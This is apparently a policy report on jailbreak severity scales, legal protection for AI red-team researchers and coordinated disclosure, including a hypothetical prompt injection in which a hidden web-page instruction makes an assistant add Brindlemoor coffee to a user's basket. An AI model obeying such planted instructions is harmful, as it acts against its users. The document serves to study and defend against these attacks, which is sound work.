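- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
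- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential scores 0.

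The reviewer adds the scores, and the total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

The company may raise the calculated level if the calculation seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; a flaw that will take a long time to repair; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

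Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover that flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been very high. Even if the technique was otherwise narrow and unreliable, a reviewer could have raised the rating to critical because the flaw was hard to find and affected software used all over the world. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated informational, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

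The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10, measures the danger to a computer running the faulty software. That danger doesn't fall just because scanners can recognise the flaw. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reports that Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10.0. Anthropic's scale instead rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, which is nothing if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

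If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, the Fable 5 finding would have a capability gain of zero and the lowest rating, informational. The government would have had to argue that Fable 5 revealed something the other models could not. Testers can check that in days, so a shared scale might well have shortened the dispute. The scale also suits Anthropic, which drafted it after losing its newest product over this finding.

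Measuring against other models has another drawback, because the least careful developer could lower everyone's severity scores. If an attacker can cheaply get dangerous help from one company's model, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less, so its score may fall. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four leading models. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. Measuring against other models is still the right way to decide whether to withdraw a particular model, because removing Fable 5 does little good if attackers can switch to something else. But a low score doesn't show that the industry as a whole is safe.

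Adding the scores can also hide a severe flaw. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain and 0 on the rest would have the same total as a mild one that scored 1 on each of the four axes. A reviewer could raise the first jailbreak's level, but under the draft that reviewer may work for the company whose model has the flaw.

The discoverability axis also gives the same flaw a higher score if the reporter publishes it than if they keep quiet. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a company shouldn't take longer to fix a flaw just because the reporter has agreed to stay silent.

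### Other scales, and the search for a standard

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. The two overlap a good deal:

| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker now do that was out of reach before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, among cyberattack tasks | Universality, within one domain or across several |
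| Does it work for one answer, a conversation, or a long task by an agent? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The most useful addition is depth, because a jailbreak that yields one answer is less dangerous than one that keeps an agent working through every stage of an attack. CNAS also covers harms other than cyberattacks. But it offers no scores and no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about the response.

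0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third scale, from Mozilla's bounty programme, which runs from 0 to 10. The share of AI companies affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and flexibility across subjects and danger of the outputs for 30% each. A jailbreak with full marks for flexibility and danger scores 6.65 if it affects one company in five and one model in ten, and 10 if it affects them all. Anthropic's scale could rate a widespread jailbreak lower, because attackers gain less from any one model when many others offer the same ability. Mozilla's scale ranks techniques, so Anthropic's is better suited to deciding what to do about a single model.

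The software industry's experience is a reason not to tie consequences to any such number. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July, notes that US federal agencies have stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines. They now use a method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A CVSS score doesn't reflect that, or how exposed a particular system is. The article argues that jailbreak scores will have the same gap, since a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller risk than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

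The most important development since July came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The Forum has proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS that considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, published on November 10. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had worked on Anthropic's draft, and the Forum's criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four, so the proposal probably grew out of that draft. OpenAI's and Meta's membership could make it more of a common standard. But it is still a proposal, xAI is not a member, and agreeing on a rating would not commit any company to a response.

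### Should the consequences be binding?

Without binding consequences, a company can ignore a report, or pay for it and leave the flaw unfixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even developers who listen dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for repairs and give no guarantee of acting. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on its successor, so the developer apparently released the new model without fixing a known problem.

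The best argument against binding consequences is the Fable 5 case. After a disputed report, a government order cut off everyone's access to a useful system, including the defenders it was helping. Once the model had its new classifier, it did better in FAR.AI's tests than two competitors that had stayed on sale. Those tests came after the suspension and can't settle how strong the original safeguards were, but they suggest that the order didn't target the model that most needed it.

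No government could sensibly order a withdrawal every time someone finds a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A rule that banned any model with a jailbreak would eventually ban every model, as Anthropic warned. A government could still set a higher threshold and require action on jailbreaks that are broad, easy to use and dangerous. On a scale like Anthropic's, those should be a small minority.

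Binding rules would also change how companies behave before anyone confirms a flaw. If a "critical" rating can take a product off the market, the company has a strong reason to rate the flaw "high" instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies already gain from low ratings, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They add that fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from acknowledging a report, since a written record might later help someone prove negligence. A harsh rule could therefore leave regulators with fewer reports and lower ratings without making the models safer.

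Rivals might also abuse the rules, because a company that could get a competitor's model suspended by reporting a jailbreak would have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Nothing suggests that Amazon did this, and it had something to lose from a suspension because its cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models. Still, a report alone shouldn't trigger a suspension. Most reports to Google's AI bounty led to no fix, so a company that suspended a product after every report would usually do so needlessly.

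These problems are good reasons for a law to require a response but not set the outcome in advance. It could require a company to acknowledge a serious report, reproduce the attack, tell a regulator the result, and either repair the flaw in time or explain why it can't. The heaviest penalties would then be for hiding a flaw or failing to act on it, so a company that reported a critical flaw promptly would be better off than one that rated it low to avoid attention. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, similarly calls for "real consequences" for companies that hide known risks.

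Anthropic has accepted some of these duties voluntarily. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards for independent testing, and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such regulation would help a company that already does this work by imposing the same costs on its competitors, but it would also apply to the developers that now send automated replies.

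### Who should grade, and how fast must a company act?

Independent grading would weaken the incentive to rate flaws low, but the obvious candidates have interests of their own. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak and its variants, testing it on models across the industry, and judging its severity. Both agencies have the expertise and can handle secret information. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5, so the same department would grade the flaw and impose the penalty.

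Barton-Cooper and Gleave would start by having each company publish grading rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. A company could overrule the assessor only with its leaders' approval, and its published statistics would have to include how often it did so. In the longer run, they want a separate organisation, a kind of clearinghouse, to do the grading. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers and might expect to get some of that work. But the appeals system is cheap and doesn't depend on who eventually does the grading.

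Resilient Cyber would rather leave the scale itself to an established standards body, preferably OWASP, a software-security organisation that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, including data poisoning. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes furthest, proposing that the government define hazard levels for models, much as it does for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies. The levels would determine in advance what safeguards a model needs, so officials would still need a way to rate a particular jailbreak.

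The evidence should go to more than one reader, no matter who does the grading. In June, a few outside experts with access to the paper and several models could have repeated Anthropic's comparison within days. They could have published a severity rating and their reasons without revealing the technique.

Fixed response times are hard to design. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. If the clock starts at confirmation, a company can gain time by confirming the flaw slowly. It would be better to start the clock when the report arrives, with a short deadline for deciding whether the attack works.

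The deadline for a repair should depend on the kind of repair needed. A company can retrain a classifier much faster than it can fix a more basic weakness. A single short deadline would encourage companies to block the exact wording in the report and declare the problem solved, or to block so much that the model becomes useless for honest work. A regulator could discourage both by testing variants of the attack, as CNAS suggests, and by requiring the company to publish how many more harmless requests it now blocks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want each company's repair times made public, which would help regulators set realistic mandatory deadlines.

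While experts argue about a flaw, the company can often restrict the affected ability and leave the rest of the system running. Anthropic's software already sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the company could probably have sent every security-related request there for a week or two. Defenders would still have lost their best tool during that time, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. The June order ruled this out because it barred people from the whole model. CNAS lists access by verified identity as another step short of a shutdown, and that would also have been possible in June if Anthropic had already had a way to verify its users' identities.

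## Can researchers be banned, sued or prosecuted for testing a deployed model?

A company can ban a researcher from its models for almost any reason, and several have banned people doing public-interest testing. Lawsuits and prosecutions look much less likely, at least in the United States, and there is no widely reported case of either against someone who tested an AI model in good faith. Researchers still have little firm protection, because most company promises of protection cover only the search for security flaws. Someone who tests a chatbot for bias, planted opinions or harmful answers usually depends on the company's goodwill.

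The table separates the four risks. The legal entries describe US law.

| Risk | Who can act | What they have to show | Known cases among AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an account | The company | Usually nothing to anyone outside the company | Yes, at four companies or more |
| A lawsuit for breaking the terms of service | The company | That the researcher accepted the terms and broke them, and that this caused a loss | None widely reported |
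| Anti-hacking law | Federal prosecutors, or a company that suffered a loss | That the researcher got into a computer, or part of one, without permission | None widely reported |
| Copyright law on technical locks | Anyone the act injured, or prosecutors if the motive was money | That the researcher got round a technical measure controlling access to a copyrighted work | None widely reported |

### Losing an account

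Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Midjourney, an image generator company, suspended people most often. The paper withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the companies had good reasons. It describes only one case, in which Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, found what the paper calls a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's system. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and a company may also block the credit card and email address the researcher would use to open a new account.

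Fear of a ban probably affects more people than bans do, since researchers need the same accounts for their other work. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said some also worry about their chances of getting a job at the company. The paper adds that people may choose milder subjects to avoid trouble, for example testing a model's text but not its images.

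This evidence comes from the authors' own experience and from informal conversations with colleagues. It leaves out anyone the risk had already deterred from testing, and it can't show how common bans are. Longpre and colleagues also say OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

They also compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found neither at Anthropic, Meta or Cohere, so a researcher who lost an account there might never have learned why.

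Researchers avoid most of these risks when they test models with downloadable weights, because they can run them on a private computer with no account to lose. This is one reason so much testing has focused on Meta's Llama models. Researchers still need a licence, and Llama 2's licence ended if someone used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### Breaking the terms of service

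Jailbreaking a model breaches the user's contract with most large AI companies. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. A company can respond to a breach by closing the researcher's account and, in principle, by suing.

A company would have little commercial reason to sue over a harmless test. A court normally awards a company the loss it can prove, and a few hundred strange prompts cost it a few dollars of computing time. The lawsuit would also draw attention to whatever the researcher had found.

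The threat of a lawsuit can still deter researchers, because they would have to pay a lawyer even if they won. Midjourney's terms in December 2023 warned anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues say the company changed its terms to deter research into copyright. They also cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit. X is a different kind of product, but the report suggests that a company can discourage a lot of research without suing each researcher.

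### Anti-hacking law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Federal prosecutors can bring charges, and a company can sue if it suffered a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year.

For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether someone could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court largely settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Court decided by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. On the majority's reading, liability depends on whether a person is allowed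 to access a particular file or system, whatever their motive.

A customer who sends a jailbreak to a chatbot is in a similar position to the sergeant, because the company lets customers send prompts but objects to that particular prompt. A prompt injection that opens a stranger's mailbox is much riskier for the tester, because nobody gave the tester access to the mailbox.

The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can limit access or whether written rules can too, so a company could still argue that its terms had withdrawn permission. That argument is stronger once the company has told a particular person to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a business had accessed Facebook without authorisation by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban therefore takes a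 bigger legal risk than one who breaks the rules once.

Criminal charges became less likely in May 2022, when the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote its definition, which covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Under the policy, prosecutors also should not bring a case only because someone broke the terms of a web service that is open to the public, as most chatbots are. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws to extort money from the owner.

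The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. The closest an AI company has come to using an accusation of hacking in court was in February 2024, when OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Times was gathering evidence against OpenAI, so we can infer little from this about how the company would treat an academic. But it does show that a company may call unwelcome testing "hacking" when it has enough at stake.

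### Copyright law and technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. It can apply to AI testing because software is a copyrighted work, and someone might argue that a model's safeguards control access to it. Most violations lead to a civil lawsuit. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be a crime, which might worry a tester who hopes to be paid.

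Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested another that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias, and share their methods (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Academics, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, supported a broader version covering research into AI trustworthiness. In a joint letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that researchers had already run into such access controls and that the law was hindering legitimate work. The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote in favour of protecting such research.

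The Copyright Office refused the exemption. According to the National Law Review, it reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from other people's control of online platforms, not from copyright law. It called Section 1201 "ill-suited" to basic policy questions about new technology (Ritti, 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*) and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

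The refusal helped researchers more than it might seem. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, explain that the Office considered three common techniques and concluded that none of them violates Section 1201 by itself:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

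A researcher who receives a legal threat under Section 1201 for one of these can now cite the Office's reasoning. That is a good argument, but weaker than an exemption, because a court could read the statute differently. Geiger and Chopra also warn that the law probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose. The Office was interpreting only copyright law, so opening a new account after a ban may comply with Section 1201 and still give a company an argument under the CFAA.

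The U.S. Copyright Office opened its next round of exemptions in June 2026, with petitions due by August 24, and published its proposed rules in October. The exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Why security protections may not cover AI tests

Protections for researchers began with ordinary software, so they usually refer to a "security flaw or vulnerability". IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) uses that phrase, and its wording is nearly the same as the Justice Department's. Geiger and Chopra point out that people also test AI systems for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and fake intimate images, and that a court or company may not count these as security matters. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) likewise complained that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

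A researcher who gets an assistant to reveal another customer's emails has plainly found a security flaw. If the researcher instead tests for ethnic bias by asking the assistant to assess identical job applications under different names, there may be no vulnerability in the usual sense, and the protection may not apply.

Testing for poisoning is harder to classify. Someone who plants opinions in training data has attacked the system, so a search for such tampering is arguably security research even if it finds nothing. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model is unfair to small coffee brands would ask it the same several hundred questions about Brindlemoor. The two tests would look identical in the company's records because they differ only in purpose.

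Google and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so their bounty rules could be used against a researcher who tests jailbreaks and claims to have been looking for a security flaw.

Longpre and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions, knowingly getting a model to generate certain images can be a crime, even as a test. They ask governments to issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create exceptions, because no company can waive these laws.

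### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that companies make two voluntary commitments, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

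Under the technical safe harbour, which covers researchers' accounts, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. It would also offer an appeals process and an independent review of research proposals. It could not block a project because the results might hurt its interests.

Both commitments would cover any behaviour the usage policy prohibits, including bias and harmful content. In return, researchers would have to:

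- test only the systems the company has listed
- report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- leave other people's data alone, and if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy

The paper's main objection to existing safe harbours is that the company decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this. A company with that power can withdraw its protection after seeing the results, and it has most reason to do so when the results are embarrassing. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on the researcher's conduct, judged afterwards against published rules and if necessary by a court.

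The objection is strong for lawsuits, where a judge would be involved anyway. It is weaker for bans, because few people would go to court over a $20 subscription. To deal with bans, the paper suggests letting universities, non-profits or a public body approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

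This arrangement would spare companies much of the vetting, but it favours people backed by institutions. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's original contest might have had nobody to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also recognise that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics, so they offer the appeals process as an alternative.

### How companies have responded

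OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what those phrases covered. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators and that company policies often discouraged them. Most of the same people wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first, but its findings are based on written policies that anyone could read.

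In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that any organisation can adopt. It supplements the platform's older statement for security research. An organisation that adopts it declares that it considers good-faith testing of its AI systems authorised and will not take legal action over it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy and the company's earlier safe harbour. The framework extends to AI safety and to unintended behaviour that could affect security.

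A researcher who has read the standard text once knows roughly what every company that uses it has promised, and a small company doesn't have to pay a lawyer to write its own. The declaration of authorisation protects researchers more than the promise not to sue does, because anti-hacking offences depend on a lack of permission. A prosecutor would struggle to convict someone whose testing the owner had publicly permitted.

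But companies don't have to adopt HackerOne's statement. It binds only those that do, so a cloud provider, a website or a customer whose data the test exposed could still sue. A company that promises not to take legal action could also still close the researcher's account. HackerOne sells its services to the companies that would adopt the statement, so it has a reason to keep the terms comfortable for them.

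*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the researchers' rights project Disclose.io, reviewed ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none includes a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers, but they could still affect researchers. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That duty would give developers a reason to block or ban anyone whose requests resemble an attack, as security researchers' requests often do.

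### Why companies hesitate

Companies reasonably fear that attackers will claim to be researchers testing the safeguards. A criminal and a red teamer may send the same jailbreak. In the Fable 5 dispute, even experts disagreed about whether a particular series of requests was an attack or routine defensive work.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who keep to the rules, so criminals would gain nothing from it. That answers the worry about lawsuits, which come after the event, but it is less convincing for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do with the answers. If the subject is a biological weapon, the company might discover that the user had lied too late to prevent serious harm.

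Reviewers will also find it hard to avoid mistakes when few of the flagged accounts belong to researchers. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts, and 200 of them belong to real researchers. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the researchers, and mistakes 5% of the other users for researchers, would restore 180 researchers' accounts and 490 others. Most of those 490 users would probably be curious rather than dangerous, but the company couldn't be sure. Approving researchers before they start testing would help, because the reviewer would have fewer false claims to sort through and more time to check each one.

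A tester who hijacks an assistant may also see the private messages of a user who never agreed to take part. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a clear statement authorising research may help a company distinguish a test from a breach. Researchers' duty to stop and delete the data limits the harm, but the company has to trust them to comply.

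These are good reasons to exclude the most dangerous subjects from a general safe harbour and to require approval for them, as the private biology bounties do, but not to ban someone for measuring racial bias or asking 400 questions about coffee.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation. Prosecutors don't have to show damage, and a researcher who acted in the public interest has no special defence. It is unsettled whether a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account has accessed anything without authorisation.

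In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering changing the Act to give a "statutory defence" to researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly. The King's Speech in May 2026 included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a defence, called this "a genuine turning point" in comments to The Record.

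The details disappointed many of the same people. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw, without checking that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the industry's workforce.

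Such a defence would be almost useless for testing AI models, because sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning, and a tester who had to stop at the first bad answer could not measure an attack success rate. Researchers would also have to carry out tests personally, and the proposals did not address whether using an AI agent would meet that condition.

The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. People in the industry answered that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The government should therefore explain why Britain would be different, although these examples don't prove that a broad defence is safe.

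The final version may be wider. On December 9, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of "national reckoning"* (2026) promised a defence "so cyber security companies can test organisations' defences without fear of prosecution". That goes beyond scanning, but it mentions only companies, not independent researchers. According to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the plan published that day does not specify who would qualify. The government has yet to publish the bill, and until Parliament passes it, researchers depend on prosecutors' judgement of the public interest. A senior police officer reassured one researcher on that basis, but people in the industry told The Record that they can't buy insurance or instruct staff based on such assurances.

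### The European Union

Each EU member state has its own criminal law on hacking, so a researcher's legal position differs between, say, Belgium and Poland. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more relevant to AI models. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's safety chapter contains something close to both of Longpre and colleagues' safe harbours. Companies that sign it agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure.

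This is stronger than anything on offer in Britain, because it covers account bans as well as lawsuits and sets out conditions that an outsider can check. But the chapter deals with "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a test for brand bias would probably fall outside it. The promise also appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected, so it may not cover someone testing from a private account. It binds only companies that sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

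### The same test under three arrangements

Suppose a researcher builds a private web page with a hidden instruction telling AI assistants to put Brindlemoor coffee in the user's shopping basket. The researcher opens the page 20 times with an assistant, using a personal account. Nobody else visits the page, and the researcher never buys the coffee.

| | Inside a bounty that covers prompt injection | Under a voluntary safe harbour | With no permission |
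|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A ban would be a mistake, which the company should correct | Safe only if the promise covers accounts | The company can close it |
| Terms of service | The company has agreed to the test | Waived, if the promise covers this kind of research | Probably broken |
| US anti-hacking law | Authorised | Authorised | A weak case, since the researcher used only a personal account and page |
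| US copyright law | No realistic claim | No realistic claim | A weak case, on the Copyright Office's reading |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | The company has consented | The company has consented | Unsettled, with no special defence |
| Payment | Possible | None | None |

The researcher runs the same harmless test under each arrangement, and the biggest practical difference is whether they keep their account. Small changes to the test can matter more than the arrangement. For example, if the researcher asks the assistant for its opinion of Brindlemoor 400 times to look for a planted preference, the bounty probably no longer applies, and a safe harbour limited to security flaws may not either.

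If the researcher puts the hidden instruction in a review on a real shopping site, the AI company's permission is not enough. The shop has its own terms and never agreed to the test, and its customers' AI assistants might read the review and add coffee to their baskets.

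## Who should learn of a flaw, and when?

Every company whose model has the flaw should get the full details immediately, and if the flaw is dangerous, so should a government body that can test it. The public should hear about it once the companies have had a fair chance to fix it, but seldom in enough detail to repeat the attack. The software industry has followed a similar procedure for decades. AI companies follow it inconsistently, and the bounties that pay most for jailbreaks have some of the strictest secrecy terms.

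### The procedure in ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company. The company confirms the report and writes a fix during an embargo, which usually lasts a few months. The company or a coordinator then publishes an advisory that lists the faulty versions and what customers should install. If the company does nothing, the finder can publish when the embargo ends, so the company has a reason to hurry.

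A flaw in a shared component can affect many companies at once, and the finder may not know all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how CERT takes in reports, arranges repairs with every affected company, manages the embargo and helps publish the advisory. Researchers could traditionally also tell other affected parties privately before the embargo ended. These practices kept any single company from controlling a finding and burying it.

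Software advisories are urgent because customers have to install the fix themselves. Customers of an online AI model have nothing to install, but an advisory about a jailbreak is useful in other ways. A shop that built its assistant on the model can add its own checks, other developers can look for the same weakness, and outsiders can test whether the fix works.

### One jailbreak, eight services

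The CERT Coordination Center applied the procedure to jailbreaks in the spring of 2025. Two researchers had each reported a technique that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first technique and seven by the second, with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on both lists. CERT rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach across the industry raised the risk.

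CERT notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, and it published the notice on April 25. The first five had 50 days' warning, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsored the notice, but CERT told DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on the same day as OpenAI. A neutral coordinator should do this, because DeepSeek's users were exposed too. Both lists of affected services also include Microsoft's Copilot, but the notice gives no notification date for Microsoft.

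The notice gave very little information about the repairs. CERT wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. Its entry reads "not affected" for one of the techniques, although CERT had listed DeepSeek among the services affected by both. The other six companies' entries read "unknown".

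A software advisory can name the version that fixes a fault, but a new model version seldom eliminates a jailbreak completely. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a June 2026 post by Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, reports that its count of working bypasses fell from 130 to 91 to 11 across successive Claude models. The last count was for a model on its first day of release. This is a big improvement but still a partial one, so an honest advisory would have to report a measurement, for example that the original prompts and 200 variants worked in fewer than 1% of attempts on a named version of the model.

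Partial repairs also make it harder to decide when an embargo should end. Suppose a researcher finds a phrasing that gets three companies' assistants to write fake customer testimonials for Brindlemoor coffee. The first company blocks it within a week, the second needs two months and the third never replies. If the researcher publishes the phrasing after a week, anyone can use it on the other two assistants, but if the researcher waits for the third company, the public may never hear about the flaw. The best compromise is to fix a publication date in advance, so that the slowest company can't delay it. If the phrasing still works on any of the assistants on that date, the researcher can publish the companies' names and responses but leave out the phrasing.

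Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of eight companies had a 2% chance of leaking the method during the embargo, there would be about a 15% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.98⁸). That risk is usually worth taking when any chatbot user could discover the same jailbreak, because a company can't block a method it doesn't know about.

### What the secrecy agreements forbid

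People who join Anthropic's biology programme may say that it exists and that they take part. Without the company's consent, they may not discuss any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", with people outside the programme. They must also keep quiet about the test questions, the classifiers, the models being tested and the other participants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's agreement for its biology bounty as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and say both agreements silence researchers indefinitely.

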